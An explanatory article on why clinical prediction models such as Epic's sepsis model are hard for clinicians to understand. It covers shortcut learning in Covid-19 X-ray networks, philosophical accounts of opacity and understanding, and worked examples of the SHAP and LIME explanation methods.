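# Making clinical AI models understandable to the clinicians who use them: explanation after training, readable design and joint development

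## Why are clinical prediction models hard for their users to understand?

A clinical model is a program trained on patient data to estimate a diagnosis, a risk or the effect of a treatment. Simple models have existed for decades, and a doctor can work out the results of some from a printed chart. Newer ones use machine learning, in which a computer fits the model to thousands or millions of past cases. They can analyse chest X-rays, predict that a patient's kidneys may soon fail, and estimate from a microscope slide which mutations a tumour carries.

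A clinical prediction model gives its users a short output, such as a percentage, a coloured flag or a line in the record. A nurse or doctor has to act on it or ignore it, often within minutes, and usually has no way to find out what it is based on. This lack of access is called opacity, though philosophers define the term more precisely.

### From patient records to a score on a screen

Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic, also sells the electronic record system in which the model's score appears. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. An early warning would be useful because sepsis accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), and each hour's delay in treatment is associated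 with a 4% rise in mortality.

The inputs are data the hospital already records: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs given and procedures. The label is the recorded answer the model learns to predict, here whether the patient developed sepsis. Nobody records when sepsis begins, so developers need a rule to identify cases in old records. For the second version of the model, released in November 2022, Epic used Sepsis-3, the third international consensus definition. Applied to hospital records, that definition usually requires two signs: staff took cultures and gave antibiotics, and an organ failure score rose. A different rule would classify some of these cases as non-cases, so the same training would produce a somewhat different model.

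Training is the fitting step. Version 1 was a penalised regression. Each input x has a fixed weight w, and the risk p is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The computer searches for the weights that bring p close to 1 for patients with the label and close to 0 for the rest, and the penalty discourages large weights that would only fit noise. Anyone with the list of weights could redo the sum by hand. Version 2 is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees, trained on the hospital's own patients. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the heart rate above 110? is the patient over 70?) that ends in a number. Training adds one small tree after another, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and the score is the total of the trees' numbers. Such a model has no single weight for heart rate, because the effect of a fast pulse depends on the answers to the other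 questions.

*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function, and found that boosted trees and deep sequence models were the most common. Deep models are neural networks that pass data through many layers of arithmetic, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Most models that analyze medical images are also deep neural networks.

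Developers then test the finished model on data held back from training (an internal test). Careful developers also test it on data from patients at another hospital (an external test). Once the model is in use, it recalculates the score as new measurements arrive, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold.

### What the performance figures measure

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis.

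| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alert | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag (760 of 950, also 80%). But a nurse who answers an alert wants to know how often alerts are right. This is the positive predictive value (40 of 230, or about 17%). Most alerts are false, even with sensitivity and specificity at 80%, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it.

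A lower threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each patient with sepsis to each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

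The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse in independent studies than Epic had reported. The company gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that single evaluations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found that version 2 did better, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but had a low positive predictive value and produced many alerts.

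A model with a higher AUROC can be a worse tool. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) simulated repeated predictions on patients from three cohorts. Staff using the model with the highest AUROC (0.961) would have had to check between 17.6 and 564 alerts to find one true case, depending on the setting, compared with about two for a model with an AUROC of 0.924.

The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a patient shown as 20% would then really be at 40% if the original scores were accurate. The percentages can be taken at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the disease, for example. No measure of this kind shows which features of the record or image produced the score.

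### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, Jenna Burrell divided the reasons for opacity into three kinds. One is that companies and governments keep their systems secret, for commercial advantage or to stop people gaming them. For example, Epic's sepsis models are proprietary, and for the first version the company gave a range for the AUROC without a central estimate.

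Another reason is lack of technical skill. Reading code and statistics takes specialist training, so a ward doctor given the complete source files of a boosted-tree model would probably understand it little better.

The last reason is a mismatch between computation in many dimensions and the way people think, which remains even for an expert with full access to the model. In Burrell's example, a neural network recognises handwritten digits, but its internal units do not correspond to the bars and loops that a person would mention. Even fairly small medical models have this problem. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko, 2026) describes a boosted-tree model with 61 inputs. Any of the 1,830 pairs of inputs could interact, as could larger combinations. Epic's first sepsis model was hard to understand mainly because of secrecy and its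 users' lack of training, while Epic's second sepsis model also has this mismatch.

Clinicians already use many tools that are not fully understood. Few could explain how a CT scanner works, and the action of many drugs is poorly understood. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that prediction models are different because their opacity makes it harder to check whether they will work on new patients and leaves clinicians unsure when to override them. There is a well-documented case of the first problem.

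### The Covid-19 X-ray models

In 2020, when laboratory tests were scarce, several groups published neural networks that appeared to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models the same way to see what they relied on. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the finished study the following year, according to the researchers' computer science department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

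The weak point was the data. The 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, while the 408 positive images came from an online collection that volunteers had compiled from journal figures and websites. Any systematic difference between the two archives, such as in lettering, cropping or the way patients stood, therefore predicted the label perfectly. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease is called a shortcut.

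The models did very well on held-back images from the same archives but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to mark the pixels that most influenced the output. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image borders, the shoulders and the letters that radiographers place on the film to mark left and right.

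A heat map only suggests what caused a prediction, so researchers tested the cause by swapping the letter markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log odds of Covid-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, roughly a million-fold rise in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these changed the positive image's score as much as the marker swap had, and only about four changed the negative image's score as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the frame also raised the score sharply.

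According to the paper, testing a model at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. The networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam from images in both collections, so if either is correlated with Covid-19 in both places, a model that relies on it will pass the external test. A second set of models, trained on Covid-positive and Covid-negative images from the same Spanish region, also failed when tested elsewhere.

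Who assembles the data may matter too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a Covid-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three curated by medical professionals. Four collections are too few to establish whether the curator's background matters. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positives from BIMCV, one of the three collections without these differences, but had problems once they combined them with negatives from another archive.

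### Shortcuts since then

The problem persists, although these examples are old and involve an older type of network. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves most of the rest of the image unchanged. The researchers used it to edit scans without any abnormality and tested four existing models on the results. In every model, adding a single disease also shifted the predictions for other diseases, so that fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the estimate for a hernia. Some of the shifts may have been correct, because the tool also unintentionally enlarged the heart in 35 to 50% of the images for most conditions, and a model that then reported an enlarged heart was right. This flaw is unlikely to explain the changed hernia estimates. Retraining on a mixture of real and edited scans removed most of the effect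 and improved accuracy, though the new model tended to miss one disease when another was present.

A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so it is medically connected to the disease, but a patient who has one has already been diagnosed, and a model that detects drains doesn't help with patients who have neither a drain nor a diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both images and medical text, they found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, and patterns of confidence inside the network that would be consistent with a reliance on drains. They call these findings signs, and that caution seems right, since three of the five "no drain" images they inspected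 by eye contained a drain. They have firmer evidence that the model was poorly calibrated, since its predicted probabilities were inaccurate on all three tasks tested, even though its AUROCs ranged from 0.839 to 0.905.

The same problem occurs beyond X-rays. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples in which models inferred a tumour's mutations from other features that tend to occur alongside them. On some tasks the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions based on the tumour grade that pathologists already record. General-purpose AI models have a cruder version of this fault. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models kept most of their score on medical image tests when the images were missing.

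A model's average performance can hide poor performance on some patients. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at a second hospital, even though their average performance there still looked good.

### Who needs access, and three ways to provide it

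Different people need to know different things about the same model. A developer needs to know whether it relies on shortcuts, and has the code and time to check. A hospital considering buying it needs to know how well it will perform on local patients and how many alerts staff will receive. Regulators assess the product as a whole. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), the EU's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization all emphasize robustness, fairness and transparency. Patients have to consent to care based on the model's score. Grote doubts that charts of the model's reasoning would help them, and suggests that the consent form or the clinician explain in general terms what the model does.

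Clinicians are the main users considered here. They have to decide whether to follow a model's output for a particular patient, which is a narrower and more urgent question than the developer's. They have medical knowledge that the developer lacks, but little training in statistics and only a few minutes to decide.

Researchers have tried three ways to help clinicians understand prediction models. Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to a finished model to explain its output, for example by listing the inputs that raised a patient's score. A model that is interpretable by design has a structure, such as a short table of points, that itself shows how the inputs lead to the output. In co-production, clinicians and developers decide on the data, labels, variables and tests together while they build the model. Winter and Carusi observed a project of this kind, on pulmonary hypertension,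 at a British hospital (*(De)troubling transparency*, 2022).

The routes differ in which of Burrell's sources of opacity they address, and they address secrecy least. Some post-hoc methods need only inputs and outputs, so an outsider can use them to probe a proprietary model, but they cannot reveal which patients the company trained it on or how it produced the labels. A points table is readable only if its owner publishes it. Co-production removes secrecy only for the clinicians who take part.

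Clinicians' lack of technical skill is easier to address. Explanations and readable models both describe predictions in familiar terms, such as blood pressure and age, although their charts take some learning. Clinicians who help build a model also learn some of what its developers know.

Only interpretable design removes the mismatch between what the model computes and what a person can follow, because it keeps the computation small enough to understand. A post-hoc explanation gives a simpler account of the computation, so its value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes. Co-production can show clinicians what went into the model, though the computation remains just as hard to follow. That knowledge is enough to catch some faults. For example, a radiologist working with the developers of the Covid-19 models could have objected that the positive and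 negative images came from different archives, even without understanding how the network worked.

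## What counts as understanding a model?

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to know, or be able to do, to understand a model. Their accounts are easier to compare on a single case. Take an invented patient, a 74-year-old man two days after a hip operation. His record lists a 68% risk of acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The score comes from a boosted-tree model with 61 inputs and 300 trees, and each tree sorts him using four questions. The developers counted past patients as having had the injury if their creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, had risen to one and a half times its usual level. The doctor on call has ten minutes to decide whether to stop the man's ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, to order fluids and another blood test, or to leave things as they are.

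### Opacity as missing knowledge

The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Humphreys left "relevant" open because it varies with the process and the person. For example, a step in a proof that one mathematician needs written out may be too trivial for another to mention. A process is essentially opaque to someone who by nature cannot know all of those elements. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque because they involve more steps than any person or group could check. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies his definition to machine learning, where training adjusts too many weights for anyone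 to follow.

Under this definition, the model on the ward is opaque to everybody. The doctor does not know how it arrived at 68%, and even the developer, who has all the code, does not know every relevant element. The definition is therefore a poor guide to what would help the doctor, because it does not distinguish someone who knows nothing about the model from someone who lacks one detail. Humphreys remarked that a definition of partial opacity would be easy to construct, and Beisbart has since proposed one, in which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

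Researchers also disagree about where opacity comes from. Humphreys and others trace it to people's limits, such as a lack of skill or the nature of the human mind. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from those limits or vary with them. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that "opacity" can refer either to a property of the system or to the situation of the person using it. A course in statistics might help the doctor with opacity that comes from her own lack of knowledge, but if Alvarado is right, some opacity would remain whatever she learned.

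### The algorithm, the code and the single run

Humphreys had suggested in earlier work that a computation would become transparent, in principle, if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. To try this with the alert, the doctor would have to answer 1,200 yes-or-no questions and then add up 300 numbers. At five seconds each, the questions alone would take 100 minutes. She would then have confirmed the arithmetic without learning why this man scores 68% and the man in the next bed scores 12%.

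In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel makes the same objection about large programs and neural networks. A doctor could trace every step without learning how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result, and would learn little about other patients' paths from tracing one patient's. Creel instead proposes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data.

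Creel points out that machine learning complicates functional transparency because it involves two algorithms, one that does the training and one that the training produces. The kidney model's developers know the training algorithm exactly, but the learned algorithm is spread over 300 trees, and nobody can state it in a form a doctor could use.

Structural faults can go unnoticed for years. In Creel's example, cosmologists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had missed. The kidney model might have a similar fault if, say, its code filled in the hospital average whenever a patient had no earlier creatinine result. The doctor cannot discover this at the bedside, but she can check the run. In a minute or two, she could find a mislabelled blood sample or a value entered in the wrong unit in the record, and either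 would justify ignoring the score even if she knew nothing about trees. This fits Creel's claim that a person can have any one kind of transparency without the others.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, put more weight on functional knowledge. They argue that explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, and that safety depends on knowing this. It is reasonable to expect this knowledge of a developer or a regulator, but it is hard to see how a doctor could acquire it during a shift. Creel's account doesn't cover the doctor's situation well either, because Creel deliberately excludes opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and considers only the opacity that skilled users and creators face.

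### What a doctor can find out in ten minutes

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, define transparency with the medical user in mind. A process is transparent to a person if and only if some feature of the process makes it practical for that person, given their resources, to know its epistemically relevant elements. Resources include training, and the relevant elements can include any information that could make a difference to a practitioner's goals, such as meeting a patient's needs. They want doctors to have this access so they can weigh a model's reasons against their own. It can be called epistemic accessibility, the extent to which a user, with their own training and time, can learn what they need to judge a model's output.

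By this definition, the alert might be transparent to the hospital's data scientist on a Monday morning and opaque to the doctor at 3 a.m. the next day. Lim and colleagues say they are concerned only with the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning, which affects experts too. But the definition refers to the user's training, so it also covers lack of skill, which is an advantage on a ward.

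They then use "transparent" more narrowly than the definition suggests, applying it only to models that a person can read directly and models that come with a separate high-fidelity explanation. They concede that any black-box model worth using may have no such explanation, or only one too complicated for anyone to follow, but they take no position on whether this is so.

### Grasping an explanation

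A doctor could know many facts about a model and still not understand it. Many philosophers hold that understanding also requires grasping an explanation, and they usually describe grasping as an ability. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) adopts an account of this kind, in which a person understands why something happened if they grasp an explanation of it. An explanation consists of information about causal patterns, and grasping it means accepting it and being able to use and manipulate that information. In this account, X causes Y if changing X, without changing anything else that independently affects Y, changes Y across a range of circumstances. Understanding comes in degrees, and a feeling of insight is not enough.

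This suggests two tests for the doctor. The first is whether she can predict the score before she sees it. The second is whether she can say how it would change if an input changed, for example that a normal creatinine result would have brought it below the alert threshold, while making the man ten years younger would hardly have moved it. The second test is more informative because she could pass the first without understanding the model. If the model's output usually matches her own judgement, she can predict it from her own assessment of the patient, but her predictions will fail when the two differ.

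Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, separate explanation from understanding. On one classical account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. An explanation of the alert would then list every question in every tree (4,500 of them, if each tree is complete), the numbers at the ends of the branches and the patient's 61 inputs, from which the 68% follows. Doubling the number of trees would make the list longer but no less of an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues make the same argument about three other accounts of explanation and conclude that complex models remain explainable. Complexity reduces people's ability to understand the explanations, so the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is a trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

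Their remedy is "interpretation", which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. A local interpretation covers fewer cases than the original. Their example is the function |x|, which turns negative numbers positive. The simpler rule f(x) = x is enough for someone interested only in positive numbers, but it is wrong for every negative number. The kidney model might behave similarly, with risk rising when a patient has either too little fluid or too much. The rule "less fluid, more risk" would then be accurate for a dehydrated patient but dangerous if used to advise one with too much fluid.

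An interpretation can also be approximate. It can replace the model f with a simpler function g whose outputs stay close to those of f, for instance by keeping the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))² small across the inputs. Or it can keep the structure of the original explanation and express it in more familiar terms.

This view implies that a printout nobody can follow counts as an explanation, and Erasmus and colleagues accept this. Philosophers with a more pragmatic view would say that an explanation has failed if its audience learns nothing from it. Whether the printout is called an explanation makes little difference to the doctor, since both sides agree that it would not help her.

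### Can a false account give understanding?

Approximation raises a harder problem, because an approximate account of a model is strictly false. Suppose clicking the alert opens a panel listing rising creatinine, ibuprofen and low blood pressure, each with a number for its contribution. A separate linear model produced the list by imitating the trees for patients similar to this one, but the trees themselves do not add up contributions. Boris Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, say that explanations of this kind provide only "ersatz understanding", in which people falsely believe that they understand the model better. As Fleisher reconstructs the objection, the explanation computes a different function from the model and sometimes gives a different answer, so it probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that the explanation differs from the model in both ways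 but rejects the conclusion.

His defence draws on Catherine Elgin, who argued in *True Enough* (2017) that falsehoods can contribute to understanding. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and do not attract one another. "There are no such molecules," Elgin wrote, but a student who learns the law still understands something about why the pressure in a sealed container rises when it is heated. The van der Waals equation is more accurate but harder to use.

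Fleisher's other example departs further from the truth. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to hungry companions. To explain how this behaviour could evolve, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. These assumptions remove everything that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing. Fleisher thinks that LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, simplifies in comparable ways. It replaces the AI model with something a person can follow, sets minor influences to zero to mark them as unimportant, and ignores some real influences so that the user can focus on the pattern that matters to them.

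The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but physicists know when the gas law is roughly accurate, whereas the doctor does not know how far she can trust the panel. Fleisher acknowledges that different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that some are easy to manipulate. He claims only that there is no objection in principle to using them.

*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* identifies another difference. In science, a simple model and a detailed one both describe the same thing, such as a gas, whereas the linear model behind the panel describes another model. Developers can test the panel's accuracy more easily than a physicist can test a theory, because they can run the kidney model as often as they like. But even a close match between the panel and the model is not evidence about kidneys.

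In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. The kidney panel could contain either. If it omits a sodium result that changed the score by a tenth of a percentage point, it does no harm. But suppose the model relied heavily on how many blood tests the staff had ordered, which mostly reflects how worried they already were. A panel that omitted this would mislead the doctor into treating the alert as independent support for her own suspicion. Both panels are false, but the second omission is worse because of the decision she is about to make.

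### Understanding the model and understanding the disease

A perfectly faithful panel would still describe only the model, but the doctor could easily read it as a description of her patient. Changing the ibuprofen entry from "yes" to "no" might lower the score at once, but stopping the drug would protect the man's kidneys only if the drug, rather than something like the inflammation he takes it for, is harming them. *Explainable AI in healthcare* argues more generally that explanation methods describe models well but often cannot supply the causal information many users want.

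Sullivan argues that a model's inner workings matter less for understanding a phenomenon than most people assume. Understanding depends instead on evidence connecting the features the model relies on to the phenomenon. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and regards opacity as largely a problem of this kind, external to the model. An opaque model could therefore help people understand a disease if other research supported the link. In related work, Sullivan rejects the idea that complex models are too unlike what they represent to provide understanding, because scientists learn from highly idealised toy models, which are also unlike what they represent. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, finds it puzzling that opaque algorithms seem to produce new understanding, and thinks this is worth explaining.

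The Covid-19 X-ray networks illustrate her point through failure. A complete account of how they worked would have taught a reader a good deal about two image archives but almost nothing about Covid-19. Lim and colleagues describe a more successful case. A model of outcomes after cardiac arrest, in patients on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, found an association with creatinine, and researchers went on to develop a new score for choosing patients, with creatinine as one of its components. The model supplied a hypothesis, but Lim and colleagues add that someone still needs to find out why creatinine is associated with the outcome, and understanding the disease depends on that work.

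Fleisher replies to Sullivan that some opacity would remain even if researchers knew exactly which features of the world a model tracks, because those features may be so complicated that they look arbitrary to a person. Creel's argument also counts against Sullivan's. On some leading accounts, explaining something means identifying its parts and how they interact, which a person who sees only inputs and outputs cannot do. People also need to know which features a model relies on before they can look for evidence about them. Sullivan's own formulation includes those features, so her argument reduces how much of a model's inner workings people need to see, but they still need to see some.

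The distinction also helps to identify what different users need from a model. A kidney researcher may hope to learn about the disease from it. The doctor on call already knows a fair amount about kidney injury but needs a way to judge this score for this man.

### Understanding for a purpose

Understanding can be defined by what a person needs it for, as Nyrup and Robinson (2022) do in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They call a model explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for its purpose. Nobody can therefore say whether a model is explainable without specifying the audience and the purpose. In their everyday example, a man called Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it. They also cite a sepsis tool whose users did not care what had caused the sepsis,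 because the treatment would be the same. These clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. A 2026 revision of the framework, announced in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, treats explanation as a goal-directed activity in a particular setting and connects it with research on AI literacy.

Grote takes the same approach. His two objections to opacity correspond to two purposes, judging whether a model will generalise and improving the decisions that clinicians make with models. He notes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise well. Larger and more varied training data might make a model generalise without anyone understanding it, although medical datasets tend to be small and contain too many misleading patterns to remove.

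In joint decisions, much depends on how well the model performs compared with the clinician. Grote says that models predicting kidney failure from patient records far outperform doctors because they combine more predictors than a person can weigh. If so, a doctor needs more than a lower estimate of her own to override a score. She needs some reason to think that particular score is wrong. Many scores may be wrong, since most alerts can be false even when a model ranks patients well.

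One objection to explanatory pragmatism is that it makes understanding too easy to claim. A vendor could declare that the doctor's only purpose is to repeat the blood test whenever the score exceeds 60%. She would then count as understanding the model, in the way Mo understands his fridge, without knowing what the score is based on. Erasmus and colleagues avoid this problem by making explanation independent of the audience, but they then have to accept that the unreadable printout is an explanation.

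Nyrup and Robinson can reply that their framework makes the vendor's choice of purpose explicit, so a hospital can reject it. They also require that people draw the inferences competently, so a panel that only reassures the doctor does not qualify. These replies answer the objection if somebody other than the vendor sets the purpose. The standard becomes demanding if the purpose is Grote's, better joint decisions, because the doctor must be able to tell which scores to follow and which to override. Reliabilists, who hold that a well-tested record of correct outputs can justify using a model nobody understands, think she can do without this ability.

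### Does knowing about the data and labels count?

Suppose the doctor knows nothing about the trees but knows how the developers defined a case. Large volumes of intravenous fluid dilute creatinine, so some patients with injured kidneys never reached one and a half times their usual level, and the training data recorded them as healthy. This gives her a reason to distrust a low score in a patient who has just received several litres of fluid, but she still cannot explain why the man with the hip operation scored 68%.

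Creel gives the clearest support for counting this as a kind of transparency. She discusses scores that courts use to predict reoffending, which can inherit racial bias by counting earlier arrests. Discovering this bias requires knowing how people collected the data, which nobody could learn from the algorithm or the code. Creel includes such knowledge in run transparency. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that explanations should consider contrasts between models and between datasets as well as between inputs. On the ward, that would mean asking why the model gives 68% when one trained on other records, or with another definition of injury, would have given a different figure.

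The answer is more divided on Erasmus and colleagues' account. One of their examples is a network trained on 41,479 mammograms to grade the density of breast tissue. It agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in a clinic. The training procedure and the dataset explain why it is usually right. To explain how it graded one image, they cite the network's weights and the image. By the same reasoning, the doctor's knowledge of the labels helps explain the kidney model's general strengths and weaknesses but not the score in front of her. Lim and colleagues would probably call her knowledge of the labels relevant information but still not call the model transparent.

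A pragmatist would judge clinicians' knowledge of where the data and labels came from by what they can do with it. If clinicians who have this knowledge are better at recognising wrong scores than colleagues who don't, there is a good case for calling it understanding. If they only feel more confident, they have the ersatz understanding that Babic and colleagues warned about.

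## What do explanations added after training tell a clinician?

The panel behind the kidney alert listed rising creatinine, ibuprofen and low blood pressure, each with a number. How the software calculated those numbers determines what a doctor can conclude from them. Four kinds of post-hoc explanation are common in clinical research. Shapley values and local surrogate models give each input a number. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, and saliency maps colour the parts of an image that influenced the output.

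A much smaller kidney model, also invented, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its two inputs are age over 70 and raised creatinine. It predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither factor, 20% with age alone, 30% with creatinine alone and 60% with both. The patient in this example has both.

### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between a patient's score and a baseline among the patient's inputs. The baseline is the average score of a set of reference patients. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the method on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

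The software adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each raises the score. Age raises the score from 10% to 20% (10 points) when it is added first, and from 30% to 60% (30 points) when it is added after creatinine, so it receives the average, 20 points. Creatinine adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so it receives 30. The 10% baseline and the two contributions add up to the score (10 + 20 + 30 = 60).

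With more inputs, the average covers every possible order. Let F be the set of all inputs, S a group of them that leaves out input i, and f(S) the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The contribution of i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, which is one half for each order in the example. The second is the change in output when i joins S. Lundberg and Lee proved that this rule is the only additive one that meets three conditions: the numbers add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes in a way that increases that input's effect.

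Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from the reference patients and averages the results. A model with 61 inputs has more than two billion billion possible groups of them, so the general version, Kernel SHAP, tests only a sample. The clinician sees a bar chart of how much each input raised or lowered the score from the baseline.

The length of a bar depends on the reference patients. When a linear model adds one percentage point of risk for each year of age, a 74-year-old gets 20 points for age if the reference patients average 54 years old and none if they average 74.

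A bar also doesn't show what would happen if the input changed. Creatinine received 30 points, but a normal result would lower this patient's predicted risk from 60% to 20%, a fall of 40 points. The model adds 20 extra points when both factors are present, and SHAP splits these equally between them. A second model that predicted 30% with age alone and 40% with creatinine alone would produce the same bars, but a normal creatinine would lower its prediction by only 30 points, so the doctor can't tell from the chart which model she has.

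The bars also don't show what causes kidney injury. The calculation uses only four outputs of the model, so it would work just as well on a model that learned from wrong diagnoses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) gives broader evidence that such numbers depend on the model. It made 93,510 comparisons between models with matching predictions, across 24 datasets, and found that explanations attributed the same predictions to different inputs when the models were of different types, such as trees and regressions. According to the paper, more data or better tuning would not remove the difference.

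### Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds simple local imitations, or surrogates, like the one behind the kidney panel. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a short linear formula g to the outputs of the model f by minimising

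Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is the weight given to that copy and shrinks as the copy gets less like the patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty for long formulas. The explanation is the list of coefficients in g.

The small kidney model allows only four versions of the record. If a copy loses half its weight for each factor removed, the best-fitting formula gives age 23 points and creatinine 33. If it loses nine tenths, they get 28 and 38. Neither setting is wrong. Lundberg and Lee noted that LIME's weights were a rule of thumb, and worked out which weights make the same fitting procedure return Shapley values.

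LIME gives a clinician a short list of patient features, each with a positive or negative number. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) shows a list for a patient with a low predicted risk of heart disease: no angina during exercise (−0.13), a certain type of chest pain (−0.02) and a flat segment in the heart tracing (+0.19). These add up to +0.04, a slight push towards disease, although the model rated the risk as low. LIME's numbers don't have to add up to the prediction, so a clinician cannot tell from the list whether something important is missing.

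LIME's formula may also fit the model badly. *Explainability in action* tested LIME on four healthcare datasets, and the formula gave the same yes-or-no answer as the model in 98% of breast cancer cases but only 54% of diabetic eye disease cases. SHAP matched the model almost perfectly, but the version for tree models has to, because its bars must add up to the model's score. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that software can estimate how well LIME's formula fits and show this to the user, and a doctor would need that estimate before relying on the list.

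Because LIME alters records at random, two runs on the same patient can give different lists. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), which describes workshops on a model of heart attack risk, reports running LIME 20 times per case for this reason. In one case, the model wrongly rated a patient as high-risk, and LIME listed an age over 75 and a history of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Both sound medically reasonable, so the list would give a doctor little reason to doubt the wrong rating.

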